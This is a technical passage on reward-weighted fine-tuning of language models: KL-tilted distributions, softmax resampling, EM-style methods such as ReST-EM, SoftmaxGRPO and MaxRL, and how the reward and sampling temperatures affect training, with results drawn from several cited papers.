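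The tilted distribution solves a specific problem: how to earn as much reward as possible without moving far from the current model. KL divergence measures the move. For a candidate distribution q it is KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), which is zero if q and π are identical and positive otherwise. The tilt maximises the expected reward minus τ times this divergence:

```
F(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − τ Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π(y) )
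     = −τ Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (π(y) exp(r(y)/τ)) )
     = τ log Z − τ KL(q ‖ π*)
```

The second line moves the reward inside the logarithm, and the third replaces π(y) exp(r(y)/τ) with Z π\*(y). Since τ log Z does not depend on q and a KL divergence is never negative, the best q is π\*.

In the example, the tilted distribution has an expected reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net score of 0.41. A model that always answered correctly would have an expected reward of 1 but a penalty of at least 0.805, for a net score of at most 0.195. That is slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged, which scores 0.2. The reward temperature therefore sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the current model.

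*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula by maximising reward while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed bound. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces this bound, so a tighter bound means a higher temperature.

### From K samples to a fitted model

Z is a sum over every possible text, so no one can compute it. Softmax resampling avoids the problem through self-normalised importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from weighted samples of another. For any quantity g(y), the average under the tilt is

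E_π\*[g] = E_π[g exp(r/τ)] / E_π[exp(r/τ)]

Replacing both averages on the right with averages over K sampled answers gives Σ w_i g(y_i), where w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ) are the softmax weights. The weights do not include π(y) because likely answers already appear more often in the sample. With a finite K, the estimate is biased towards the untilted model. If the sampler uses a temperature other than T = 1, the tilt applies to the distribution at that temperature instead.

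Supervised fine-tuning then minimises the average of −log π_new(y|x) over the redrawn answers. With enough samples, this average approaches KL(π\*‖π_new) plus a constant, so fine-tuning fits the new model to the tilted distribution by maximum likelihood. Training on the original answers instead of redrawing, with each one's loss multiplied by w_i, has the same target and avoids the extra randomness.

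Auto-CEI has a slightly different target, because it combines the redrawn answers with the original ones and deletes those that are wrong. The target is an equal mixture of π and π\*, renormalised after the wrong answers are removed. Compared with the pure tilt, it favours correct answers over refusals less strongly but suppresses errors more.

### What the tilt leaves unchanged

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two answers, a and b, makes Z cancel:

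π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π(a) / π(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ)

Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. Auto-CEI's rewards of 1 and −1 at τ = 0.4 therefore favour correct answers over wrong ones as strongly as rewards of 1 and 0 would at τ = 0.2. They raise the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one by a factor of 148, whereas rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 0.4 would raise it by a factor of 12. Temperatures from two papers are comparable only if the gaps between rewards are the same.

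The constant can also differ from question to question. Peng and colleagues subtract the expected return in each situation and report that this matters a great deal in practice, even though it cancels in the exact formula. This is probably because their training loss leaves out the normaliser Z, so without the subtraction, situations where every action has a high return would dominate the training. Softmax resampling does not need the correction because the weights for each question already add up to 1.

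If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative probability stays the same. For example, if a model solves a problem by algebra 15% of the time and by a diagram 5% of the time, the tilt at τ = 0.5 raises these figures to 49% and 16%, which is still a ratio of about three to one. The exact tilt therefore cannot favor one correct method over another. When trained models lose variety among equally rewarded answers, the cause must be finite samples, imperfect fitting or altered sampling.

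### What repeated rounds do

If each round fits its target exactly, the tilted distribution becomes the next round's starting point, and the exponential factors multiply. After k rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(k r/τ), where π_0 is the original model. A single round at temperature τ/k would produce the same distribution.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and τ = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39. A pass rate of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, which rise to 1.85, 13.7 and 101 after one, two and three rounds. The table converts the odds back to pass rates for this and other starting points.

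| Starting pass rate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The bottom rows are optimistic, since a small sample will often contain no correct answer.

Auto-CEI resets the weights to the base model each round, but the tilt still compounds because the latest model generates the answers, which already reflect the earlier tilts. If the fitting is exact, the starting weights don't affect the result. The tilt would stop compounding only if every round drew its answers from the original model.

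The starting weights matter when the fitting is incomplete. As a rough illustration, suppose that each round of fine-tuning moves the model only halfway from its starting weights to the target, measured in log-odds. If training continues from the latest weights, the pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.83 after three rounds. Restarting every round from the base model keeps the trained model closer to it, so the pass rate reaches only 0.59 after three rounds and never passes 0.65, however many rounds follow.

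The KL penalty in each round measures distance from the latest model, so it doesn't keep the model near its starting point. Without a separate constraint that does, endless rounds of exact fitting would move all the probability to the answers with the highest reward.

The compounding can happen without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train a small additional network in each round to predict the reward of partly written answers. When the model answers a question, the sum of all these networks' predictions guides the choice of text, much as the exponents add up in the formula above. This raised the length-corrected share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses that a grader preferred to GPT-4's from 30.7% to 43.8%.

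### Many small steps

A strong tilt is hard to sample from directly, and the equivalence between rounds and temperature suggests approaching it gradually. The undated notes *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describe such a procedure. The model writes an answer, and the sampler keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/τ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If the sampler rejects the answer, the model tries again. The kept answers follow the tilted distribution exactly, without the bias of a softmax over a few samples, but at a low temperature the sampler may reject a great many answers.

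With a pass rate of 0.001, rewards of 0 and 1, and τ = 0.1, the model has to write about 960 answers for each one kept. Ten rounds at τ = 1, with fine-tuning on the kept answers after each round, lead to the same target distribution. Each round then takes at most three answers for each one kept, and these figures add up to about 21 over the ten rounds.

Much of this saving depends on assuming exact fitting. After the first round, only 0.27% of the kept answers are correct, so a training set of a hundred would probably give the model no correct answers to learn from. Small steps avoid a long search for rare answers, but they require a training set large enough to include them.

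The stopping rule in the notes also looks too strict. It ends the loop when every answer in a batch would pass the acceptance test at the target temperature. But if a model started with a pass rate of 0.20 and had exactly reached its target at τ = 0.5, all 16 answers in a batch would pass the test less than 1% of the time, so the loop would usually run past the target. Counting rounds is simpler. For example, ten rounds at τ = 5 give a total tilt of τ = 0.5.

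### Weight the samples, then refit

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a statistical method that fits a model to partly hidden data by alternating between estimating the hidden part and refitting the model to that estimate. Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* that a form of reinforcement learning fits this pattern. They proved that, in some circumstances, an earlier procedure of Hinton's must increase the average reward even when it makes large changes to the model. Ordinary gradient methods don't guarantee this for large steps.

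To apply the idea to language models, we treat each answer as leading to a "success" with probability proportional to f(r), where f is never negative and never falls as the reward r rises. The hidden information is which answer led to a success. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to find the distribution of answers given a success, which is proportional to π(y|x) f(r). If f(r) = exp(r/τ), this is the tilted distribution. The maximisation step refits the model to these weighted answers by maximum likelihood.

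Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, set out why the alternation makes progress. For any distribution q over answers,

log P(success|x) ≥ E_q[log P(success|x,y)] − KL(q‖π)

The expectation step chooses the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, making it equal to the left. The maximisation step then changes the model to raise the right-hand side again, and the left must rise at least as far. Any refit that increases the weighted likelihood is enough to raise the left-hand side, even if it doesn't reach the maximum, provided the weights are exact.

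### When the reward is sure to rise

The EM argument guarantees progress in the average of f(r), but not always in the average reward. For a single question with rewards of 0 and 1, the two averages rise and fall together. But when rewards are graded and the fitting is imperfect, a few excellent answers can raise the average of exp(r/τ) while the average reward falls.

If the model fits the target distribution exactly and a given answer always receives the same reward, the average reward cannot fall. The tilt increases it by the covariance between r and exp(r/τ) under the current model, divided by Z. This increase is positive unless all the model's answers receive the same reward, in which case it is zero.

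In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for weights equal to the rewards. For a task with one decision, the gain in each round equals the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. They also proved that repeated rounds converge to the best possible policy if every reward is positive, every action starts with a positive probability, and each refit is exact. Neural networks do not refit exactly, so Štrupl and colleagues expect them to converge to a local optimum at best.

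They avoided exponential weights because these can favour the wrong action when rewards are noisy. In their counterexample, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. Weighting by 3^r instead of the reward r (τ ≈ 0.91) gives the safe action a weight of 3 and the risky one an average weight of 11/3. If each action starts with a probability of 50%, the risky action's probability rises to 55% after one round and 88% after ten, so the average reward falls.

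A maths checker that always gives the same result for the same answer does not have this problem, but a language model that grades answers on a ten-point scale might, if its scores for the same answer vary. Averaging several scores before taking the exponential would reduce the effect. If the reward can take only two values, noise cannot reverse the ranking, because an answer's average weight then always increases with its average reward.

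### From robot arms to language models

Exponential weights came to this line of work from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted to learn motor commands from rewards that had no fixed bounds, but the EM method required positive rewards. They passed the rewards through an exponential and divided by the total over the samples, which gives softmax weights. They also let the algorithm adjust the temperature as it learned, which made it converge about four times as fast in a simple example. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours, using commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. Peters and Schaal believed that this transformation of the rewards would not change which policy was best, but the counterexample later refuted that claim.

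In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) removed the current model from the target. Their target probabilities are proportional to exp(r/τ) alone, where the reward reflects how few edits separate an output from a reference answer. They sampled by making random edits to the reference, so training did not depend on the model finding good answers. The target stays fixed from round to round, so the reweighting doesn't compound. But the method requires a reference answer and treats all outputs at the same edit distance as equally good, whether or not they make sense. It improved on ordinary training in speech recognition and translation, and worked best at temperatures where training rarely used the unedited reference.

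Norouzi and colleagues also showed that their method and reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness have the same ideal solution but minimise the KL divergence from it in opposite directions. The same is true of the tilt. Fine-tuning on resampled answers minimises KL(π\*‖π_new), which is large when the new model misses answers that the target favours, whereas maximising F directly minimises KL(π_new‖π\*), which is large when the new model produces answers that the target disfavours. Both have the same optimum if the model can match the target exactly.

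Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) in 2018. It extended the EM approach to off-policy data, meaning samples from policies other than the current one. Saqur (2021) explains in the slides *Maximum A Posteriori Policy Optimisation* that MPO assumes success and infers which actions were most likely taken, rather than looking for the actions that maximise reward.

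Peng and colleagues aimed for a simpler method. It keeps recent samples in a buffer, subtracts the expected return from each reward, uses a fixed temperature, and caps very large weights so that no single sample destabilises training. Because the buffer mixes samples from several past policies, each tilt starts from that mixture and compounds more slowly. The cap gives the very best samples less weight than the exact formula would.

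### ReST-EM and the gap between theory and practice

Singh and colleagues applied the EM approach to Google's PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. It uses f(r) = r with rewards of 0 and 1, so wrong answers get no weight. This weighting is the limit of the tilt as τ approaches zero. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, or 64 to every problem in the programming benchmark APPS. They then trained the base model on up to ten correct solutions per problem.

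If the fitting were exact, one round would raise the pass rate to 1 on every training problem with a correct sample, leaving almost nothing for a second round to improve. In practice, accuracy on the MATH test problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with each round, but most of the gain on test problems came from the first round. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small training set. The pass rates in the table above therefore do not predict the results of real training, and they do not cover new questions.

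Singh and colleagues also tested whether several rounds work better than one large one. Training once on three times as many samples from the original model gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. These results slightly favour drawing fresh samples from the improved model.

Other results were more clearly positive. On the same 5,000 or so problems, training on one of the model's own solutions per problem worked better than training on one human solution per problem. A majority vote over 64 answers was right 48.8% of the time after training, up from 44.0%. Restarting from the base model each round did about as well on APPS as continuing from the latest weights. It did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data, which fits the idea that restarting keeps the model from drifting too far from the base model.

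### Filtered EM and hints

*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) treats the reasoning before an answer as the hidden part of the data. Its method, filtered EM, first appeared in December 2025. The ideal expectation step would sample reasoning from the model's distribution given both the question and the correct answer. Drawing responses until one has the correct answer does this exactly, but can take many attempts.

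One study compared three shortcuts. Rejection sampling makes one attempt and discards it if it is wrong. If the attempt is wrong, STaR shows the model the correct answer as a hint and has it try again. Prompt posterior sampling gives the hint from the start. All three keep only attempts that end in the correct answer.

Five small models learned to predict the scores that people had given to chatbot responses and to summaries. Prompt posterior sampling, which gives the model hints from the start, had the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on the responses and in 15 of 20 on the summaries. For one 7-billion-parameter model rating the coherence of responses, accuracy was 24% before training, 22% with rejection sampling, 56% with STaR and 68% with prompt posterior sampling. In the settings tested, rejection sampling remained less accurate than prompt posterior sampling even when allowed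 up to five attempts.

However, hints change the target distribution. The reasoning comes from a model that has been given the answer, and filtering does not correct for this, so the relative probabilities of different correct attempts are no longer those of the unhinted model. Lee and colleagues prove that their training objective is a lower bound on the expected reward, up to a constant, but the bound is exact only when the samples come from the model being trained, without hints. Raising a loose bound does not necessarily raise the expected reward. Lee and colleagues leave a formal analysis of the algorithm to future work.

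Hints may also work better for rating tasks than for mathematics, but Lee and colleagues did not test them on mathematics. In preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues found that showing the model the correct answer produced many more solutions with a correct result but faulty reasoning. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives these solutions full reward, so training makes them more likely.

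## What does the reward temperature do, and how should it be set?

The reward temperature τ controls how much of the training set comes from the best of the K sampled answers by setting their softmax weights w_i. As τ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the answer with the highest reward, or is split equally among the answers that tie for it. As τ grows, every weight approaches 1/K.

With equal weights, the redrawn set is a random sample of the model's own answers, so fine-tuning on it changes nothing on average. Redrawing still adds some noise, because in 16 draws with replacement from 16 answers, any given answer has a 36% chance of never appearing, however good it is.

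When rewards are only 0 or 1, a very low τ splits the weight equally among the correct answers. Graded rewards rarely tie, so a very low τ usually puts nearly all the weight on one answer. For example, if a learned reward model scores four answers 0.92, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, the top two get 54% and 44% of the weight at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 they get 88% and 12%, even though a gap of 0.02 may not reflect a real difference in quality.

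### How many answers still count

The effective sample size, 1/Σ w_i², measures how many equally weighted answers the weighted set is equivalent to. It is 16 for 16 equal weights and 1 if a single answer has all the weight. The table shows what happens to 16 answers when 4 are correct, with a reward of 1, and 12 are incorrect, with a reward of 0.

| τ | Correct share of redraws | Effective sample size |
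|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 48% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 27% | 16.0 |

A larger effective sample size is not always better. The four correct answers have equal weights at every τ, so the increase from 4.0 to 12.6 comes entirely from wrong answers.

A small temperature makes training noisier because the result depends on a few answers that the model happened to write. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) gives a bound on how many samples are enough for a reliable weighted average. The number grows with the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight. For a question with a 25% pass rate, 95% confidence requires about 32 answers at τ = 1 and 140 at τ = 0.1 under this bound. These are worst-case figures, and training usually works with far fewer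 answers, but they show how the number needed rises as τ falls.

### Exploitation and exploration

Low τ trains the model mostly on its highest-reward answers, and raising τ keeps more of its other attempts in the training set. Raising τ is a limited kind of exploration, because the softmax only reweights answers the model has already sampled. If a question has a pass rate of 1%, a sample of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and τ then makes no difference. Finding a correct answer takes more samples or a different way of sampling.

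Keeping more attempts may still help later rounds. If rewards are graded, a high τ can keep an unusual approach that scores slightly below the best and might improve with more training, but if rewards are only 0 or 1, all the extra answers it keeps are wrong.

Across questions, however, a low τ can encourage exploration, because it gives more influence to questions the model rarely solves.

### Why low τ gives hard questions more influence

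Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, worked out how τ divides learning between easy and hard questions. Their method changes one step of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. SoftmaxGRPO uses a different advantage:

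A_i = K w_i − 1

Subtracting 1 from each weight makes the advantages in each group add up to zero. In the 4-in-16 example at τ = 0.5, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.84 and each wrong one −0.61. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. Fine-tuning on softmax-resampled answers initially moves the model in the same direction on average, so the analysis applies to it too.

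With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer gets e^(1/τ) times the weight of a wrong one. In a large group, a share p of the answers is correct, so the average weight before normalising is 1 − p + p·e^(1/τ). Dividing by this average and taking the difference between a correct and a wrong answer gives

ω(p) = (e^(1/τ) − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/τ))

The average update for a question is ω(p) times the gradient of its pass rate p, so ω(p) determines how much a small gain in that pass rate counts in training. At τ = 0.1, a small gain counts 9 times as much on a question with a 10% pass rate as on one with a 90% pass rate. The ratio falls to 4.1 at τ = 0.5, 2.2 at τ = 1 and 1.1 at τ = 10.

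The weights for each question add up to 1. If only one of 16 answers is correct, a low τ gives that answer all the weight, whereas if 15 are correct, the weight is split among them.

At high τ, ω(p) is about 1/τ for every question, so all questions are weighted equally, as in ordinary policy gradients. At low τ, ω(p) approaches 1/p. GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is large both for very hard questions and for questions the model has almost mastered.

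The formula holds for large groups and two reward levels. For graded rewards, Hernandez and colleagues show that training with large groups increases the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ), which is log Z for the tilted distribution. But they prove that the average update is generally not the gradient of any objective when groups are small and there are three or more reward levels. Auto-CEI's refusals have many different rewards, so no single quantity is sure to rise as it trains.

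### The low-temperature limit

Maximising the logarithm of the pass rate gives a weight of 1/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaxRL, a training method with this objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts for much less than going from 40% to 80%. With the logarithm, the two gains count equally because each doubles the pass rate.

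The logarithm also has a useful expansion in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct:

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, but a small change lets MaxRL keep more. The basic policy gradient sums the updates from the correct answers and divides by the total number of answers, while MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of correct answers. With K sampled answers, this gives an unbiased estimate of the first K terms. More samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary policy gradients they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) constructs other objectives between ordinary reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood that can also be estimated without bias.

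In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips questions with no correct answer, which reduces the number of terms to K − 1. The weight is then

(1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)) / p

Hernandez and colleagues prove that SoftmaxGRPO has exactly this weight in the limit as τ approaches 0. The weight cannot exceed K − 1, which is 7 for groups of 8. A question with a 10% pass rate gets 4.7 times the weight of one with a 90% pass rate, instead of 9 times, because 43% of groups for the harder question contain no correct answer.

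Tajwar and colleagues found large benefits from this weighting. They trained small models to navigate mazes, using a million different ones. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In 7 of 8 comparisons, it also raised pass@k above both the starting model and the GRPO model.

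The benefit of the weighting can take a long time to appear. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL overtook both methods only after about 30 passes.

### Low temperature as exploration

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same exponential weights to encourage exploration. Its parameter β is 1/τ, and its advantages are SoftmaxGRPO's advantages multiplied by τ.

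They illustrate the idea with a choice among 100 actions. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the starting policy is concentrated on another with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary policy gradients and runs with β below 4 settled on the 0.6 action, while runs with β of 4 or more found the best one. A low τ gives a rare success much more weight than a common, fairly good result, so the policy can move away from the action it already prefers.

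They also prove that τ can be too low. With a low enough τ, one update always makes the best action more likely, but below a certain point, lowering τ further shrinks the improvement because their advantages include a factor of τ.

On maths problems, Jiang and colleagues tried β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8. With higher values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly. They recommend β = 2, which is τ = 0.5. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method reached an average pass@32 of 48.3%, compared with 45.3% for GRPO, and a single-attempt accuracy of 28.6%, compared with 26.6%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, pass@32 was 42.0%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy was about 21% with both methods.

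### What happened when researchers varied τ

Hernandez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K at seven temperatures, with groups of 4 and 8 answers. The model scored 23.0% before training, and GRPO brought it to 73.5%. The last column, calculated from the formula for ω(p), shows the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers for a question with a 25% pass rate.

| τ | Accuracy, groups of 4 | Accuracy, groups of 8 | Advantage gap at p = 0.25 |
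|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.4% | 75.8% | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 75.7% | 3.48 |
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 2.46 |
| 1.0 | 46.1% | 61.1% | 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 53.5% | 63.4% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 41.8% | 50.2% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 31.7% | 52.5% | 0.10 |

Accuracy barely changes up to τ = 0.5 and then drops sharply. The results at higher temperatures are erratic (τ = 1.3 gives higher accuracy than τ = 1.0 at both group sizes), so small differences there mean little.

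The sweep mixes two effects of raising τ, which makes the weighting more uniform across questions but also shrinks the advantages. At τ = 10 the gap is about a fortieth of what it is at τ = 0.1, so at a fixed learning rate the reward influences training much less. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, partly compensates because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. But the loss also penalises moving away from a reference model, and this penalty doesn't shrink with the advantages.

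The weaker signal probably explains most of the drop. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the advantages kept their size as the weights became uniform. The β = 0 setting, which is equivalent to standard GRPO, was at most a few points worse. The models and problems were different, so this is only indirect evidence. Repeating the GSM8K sweep with the advantages rescaled to a constant size would separate the two effects.

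With softmax resampling, fine-tuning on the redrawn answers takes full-sized steps even when the weights are nearly equal. As τ rises, more of each step comes from random sampling and less from the rewards, which a higher learning rate would not fix.

Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, was more sensitive to τ. Accuracy was highest at τ = 0.1 with groups of 8 (58.1%) and at τ = 0.3 with groups of 4 (57.8%), and it fell at higher temperatures. In some settings the answers became unusually long or very short.

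Hernandez and colleagues used the best settings from these sweeps in their comparison with GRPO, which gives SoftmaxGRPO an advantage. On Countdown, SoftmaxGRPO's 0.4-point lead over GRPO's 57.7% could easily come from that choice. The GSM8K result is more convincing, because every setting with τ up to 0.5 beat GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher with SoftmaxGRPO, by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 9.5 on Countdown.

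### How much training goes to nearly solved questions

Hernandez and colleagues point out that GRPO's high weight on easy questions does not necessarily waste training. The pass rate of a nearly solved question hardly responds to small changes in the model, so a large weight may multiply a tiny gradient. Under the simplifying assumption that the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, a question with a 95% pass rate has 44% as much influence under GRPO as one with a 50% pass rate. In the low-temperature limit of SoftmaxGRPO, it has 10% as much.

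They therefore measured how much of the total gradient came from questions at each difficulty level. On GSM8K, questions with pass rates of at least 90% contributed 36.4% of the gradient with GRPO and 10.0% with SoftmaxGRPO. On Countdown, the shares were 9.6% and 5.1%. Questions with pass rates below 50% contributed 32.4% of the Countdown gradient with GRPO and 46.7% with SoftmaxGRPO.

The Countdown figures fit the theory well, since SoftmaxGRPO's share relative to GRPO's mostly declines as questions get easier. The GSM8K pattern is irregular, because SoftmaxGRPO's share was much smaller than GRPO's on questions with pass rates of 50–70% (11.9% against 40.1%) but much larger on those at 70–90% (36.9% against 14.5%). The weights alone can't produce that reversal. The two runs may have had different numbers of questions in each range, or the measurements may be noisy.

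### Choosing a fixed value

The simplest approach is to choose one τ and keep it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest 0.1 to 0.3 for rewards between 0 and 1. Their GSM8K results suggest that any value up to 0.5 would work about as well on that task.

Auto-CEI's temperature range of 0.4 to 0.7 is for rewards that run from −1 to 1. For rewards from 0 to 1, the equivalent range is 0.2 to 0.35, which overlaps the suggested range. The values Auto-CEI used for its three tasks become 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30, all within the SoftmaxGRPO range.

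This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Auto-CEI deletes wrong answers, so τ mainly balances correct answers against refusals, whereas SoftmaxGRPO balances correct answers against wrong ones.

For graded rewards, the spread matters more than the lowest and highest values. Hernandez and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size in a large group is exp(−σ²/τ²) times the number of answers. That is 78% of the answers when τ is twice σ, 37% when τ equals σ, and 2% when τ is half of σ. A temperature that suits one reward model could therefore discard nearly all the answers when used with another.

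The spread can also change during a single run. *VGAS* (2026) reports an extreme case in discrete diffusion models, which generate an output over many steps. The spread of the reward signal fell by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 over those steps, so any fixed temperature either concentrated the weights on a few candidates at the start or left them nearly equal by the end. VGAS avoids this by dividing the signal by its current spread.

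### Solving for τ from a limit on change

Instead of choosing τ, one can choose how far the weights may move from equal and then calculate τ. If ε is the largest permitted KL divergence between the weights and equal weights, the right τ minimises

τε + τ log( (1/K) Σ exp(r_i/τ) )

Relative entropy policy search (REPS), a robotics method from 2010, and MPO both set their temperatures this way. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 makes τ ten times as large, so the weights stay the same.

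In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) apply such a limit to each group of answers separately. They train a model on a single scientific or engineering problem to find one excellent solution. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 8 groups of 64 solutions, and each group starts from a different earlier solution. For each group, a simple numerical search finds the τ at which the KL divergence equals ln 2 (about 0.69). The divergence would also be ln 2 if the better half of the solutions shared all the weight equally, so the rule is roughly as selective as keeping only that half.

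Yuksekgonul and colleagues adopted the rule because no constant temperature worked well across tasks. Early in training, a few solutions were far better than the rest, and a low τ made the updates unstable. Later, the improvements became so small that the same τ gave the answers nearly equal weights. For example, at τ = 0.5, a reward gap of 0.5 gives the better answer 2.7 times the weight of the other, but a gap of 0.01 gives it only 2% more weight.

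They compared the options on a task that involved speeding up a GPU program, where lower times are better:

| Training | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| τ adapted to each group | 1,203 |
| Constant τ = 0.5 | 1,484 |
| Average reward, no exponential weights | 1,986 |
| No training, search only | 2,061 |

Only the adaptive version beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. However, this was one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a constant or scheduled temperature tuned for that task might have done better. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) builds on the same ln 2 rule.

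For rewards of 0 and 1, Hernandez and colleagues propose a similar rule that calculates τ from a target effective sample size, but they have not tested it.

### Should τ rise as accuracy rises?

Auto-CEI sets τ to the starting model's accuracy, within limits, so that a stronger model keeps more variety. The rules based on KL divergence and effective sample size mostly give a stronger model a lower τ. The table shows the τ that each rule would select for a question with 16 answers and rewards of 0 and 1. The Auto-CEI values use the accuracy on each question instead of the model's overall accuracy, and are halved to match the reward scale.

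| Correct answers out of 16 | KL divergence of ln 2 | Effective sample size of 8 | Auto-CEI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 12 | no solution | no solution | 0.35 |

With 12 correct answers, no τ satisfies either the KL rule or the sample-size rule, because even the lowest τ spreads the weight over all 12. In practice, τ would fall to the minimum the program allows.

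There is little reason to raise τ when rewards are 0 and 1. With 12 correct answers, the model already has plenty to learn from, and raising τ from 0.20 to 0.35 increases the effective sample size only from 12.1 to 12.5, by adding weight to wrong answers. With 2 correct answers, the same change increases the effective sample size from 2.2 to 3.8, but it also cuts the correct share of redraws from 95% to 71%. A low τ is therefore better in both cases if the checker is reliable. If too few answers are correct, drawing more samples is better than giving weight to wrong answers.

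Refusals further weaken the case for Auto-CEI's rule. A correct answer has 3.5 times the weight of a refusal with a reward of 0.5 at τ = 0.4, but only twice the weight at τ = 0.7. The rule therefore gives refusals more relative weight when training more accurate models, which have less reason to refuse.

Auto-CEI also measures accuracy only once, before expert iteration begins, so τ stayed at 0.52 on Blocksworld while accuracy rose to 75%. It uses one τ for the whole task, so questions that the model always fails get the same τ as questions that it nearly always solves.

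Raising τ makes more sense when the rewards are graded and imprecise. As a model improves, its answers may all score close to the maximum, with differences that are mostly noise. A higher τ then keeps training from favoring some answers because of that noise. The ln 2 rule would instead lower τ until some answers clearly outweighed others, even if they had only been lucky. The rule suits program running times better than the scores of a learned reward model, because running times can be measured again to confirm a small gain.

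## How does the sampling temperature affect what can be found?

The reward temperature τ only reweights answers that the model has already written. Whether a correct answer is among them depends on the sampling temperature T and on K, the number of samples.

For a question with pass rate p, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a pass rate of 1%, pass@K is 15% for 16 samples and 62% for 96. If a different temperature raised the pass rate to 3%, 16 samples would succeed 39% of the time, about as often as 48 samples at 1%.

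The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average pass rate in it overestimates the share of questions solved. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard programming problems, and 0.5% of its single attempts succeeded. If every problem had that pass rate, the model would solve 27% of them with 64 attempts each. It solved 21.9%, because its successes were concentrated on some of the problems.

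### Why the best temperature depends on the number of samples

Raising the temperature makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often. This helps when the right approach is one the model rarely takes, but it also causes mistakes in steps the model would otherwise get right.

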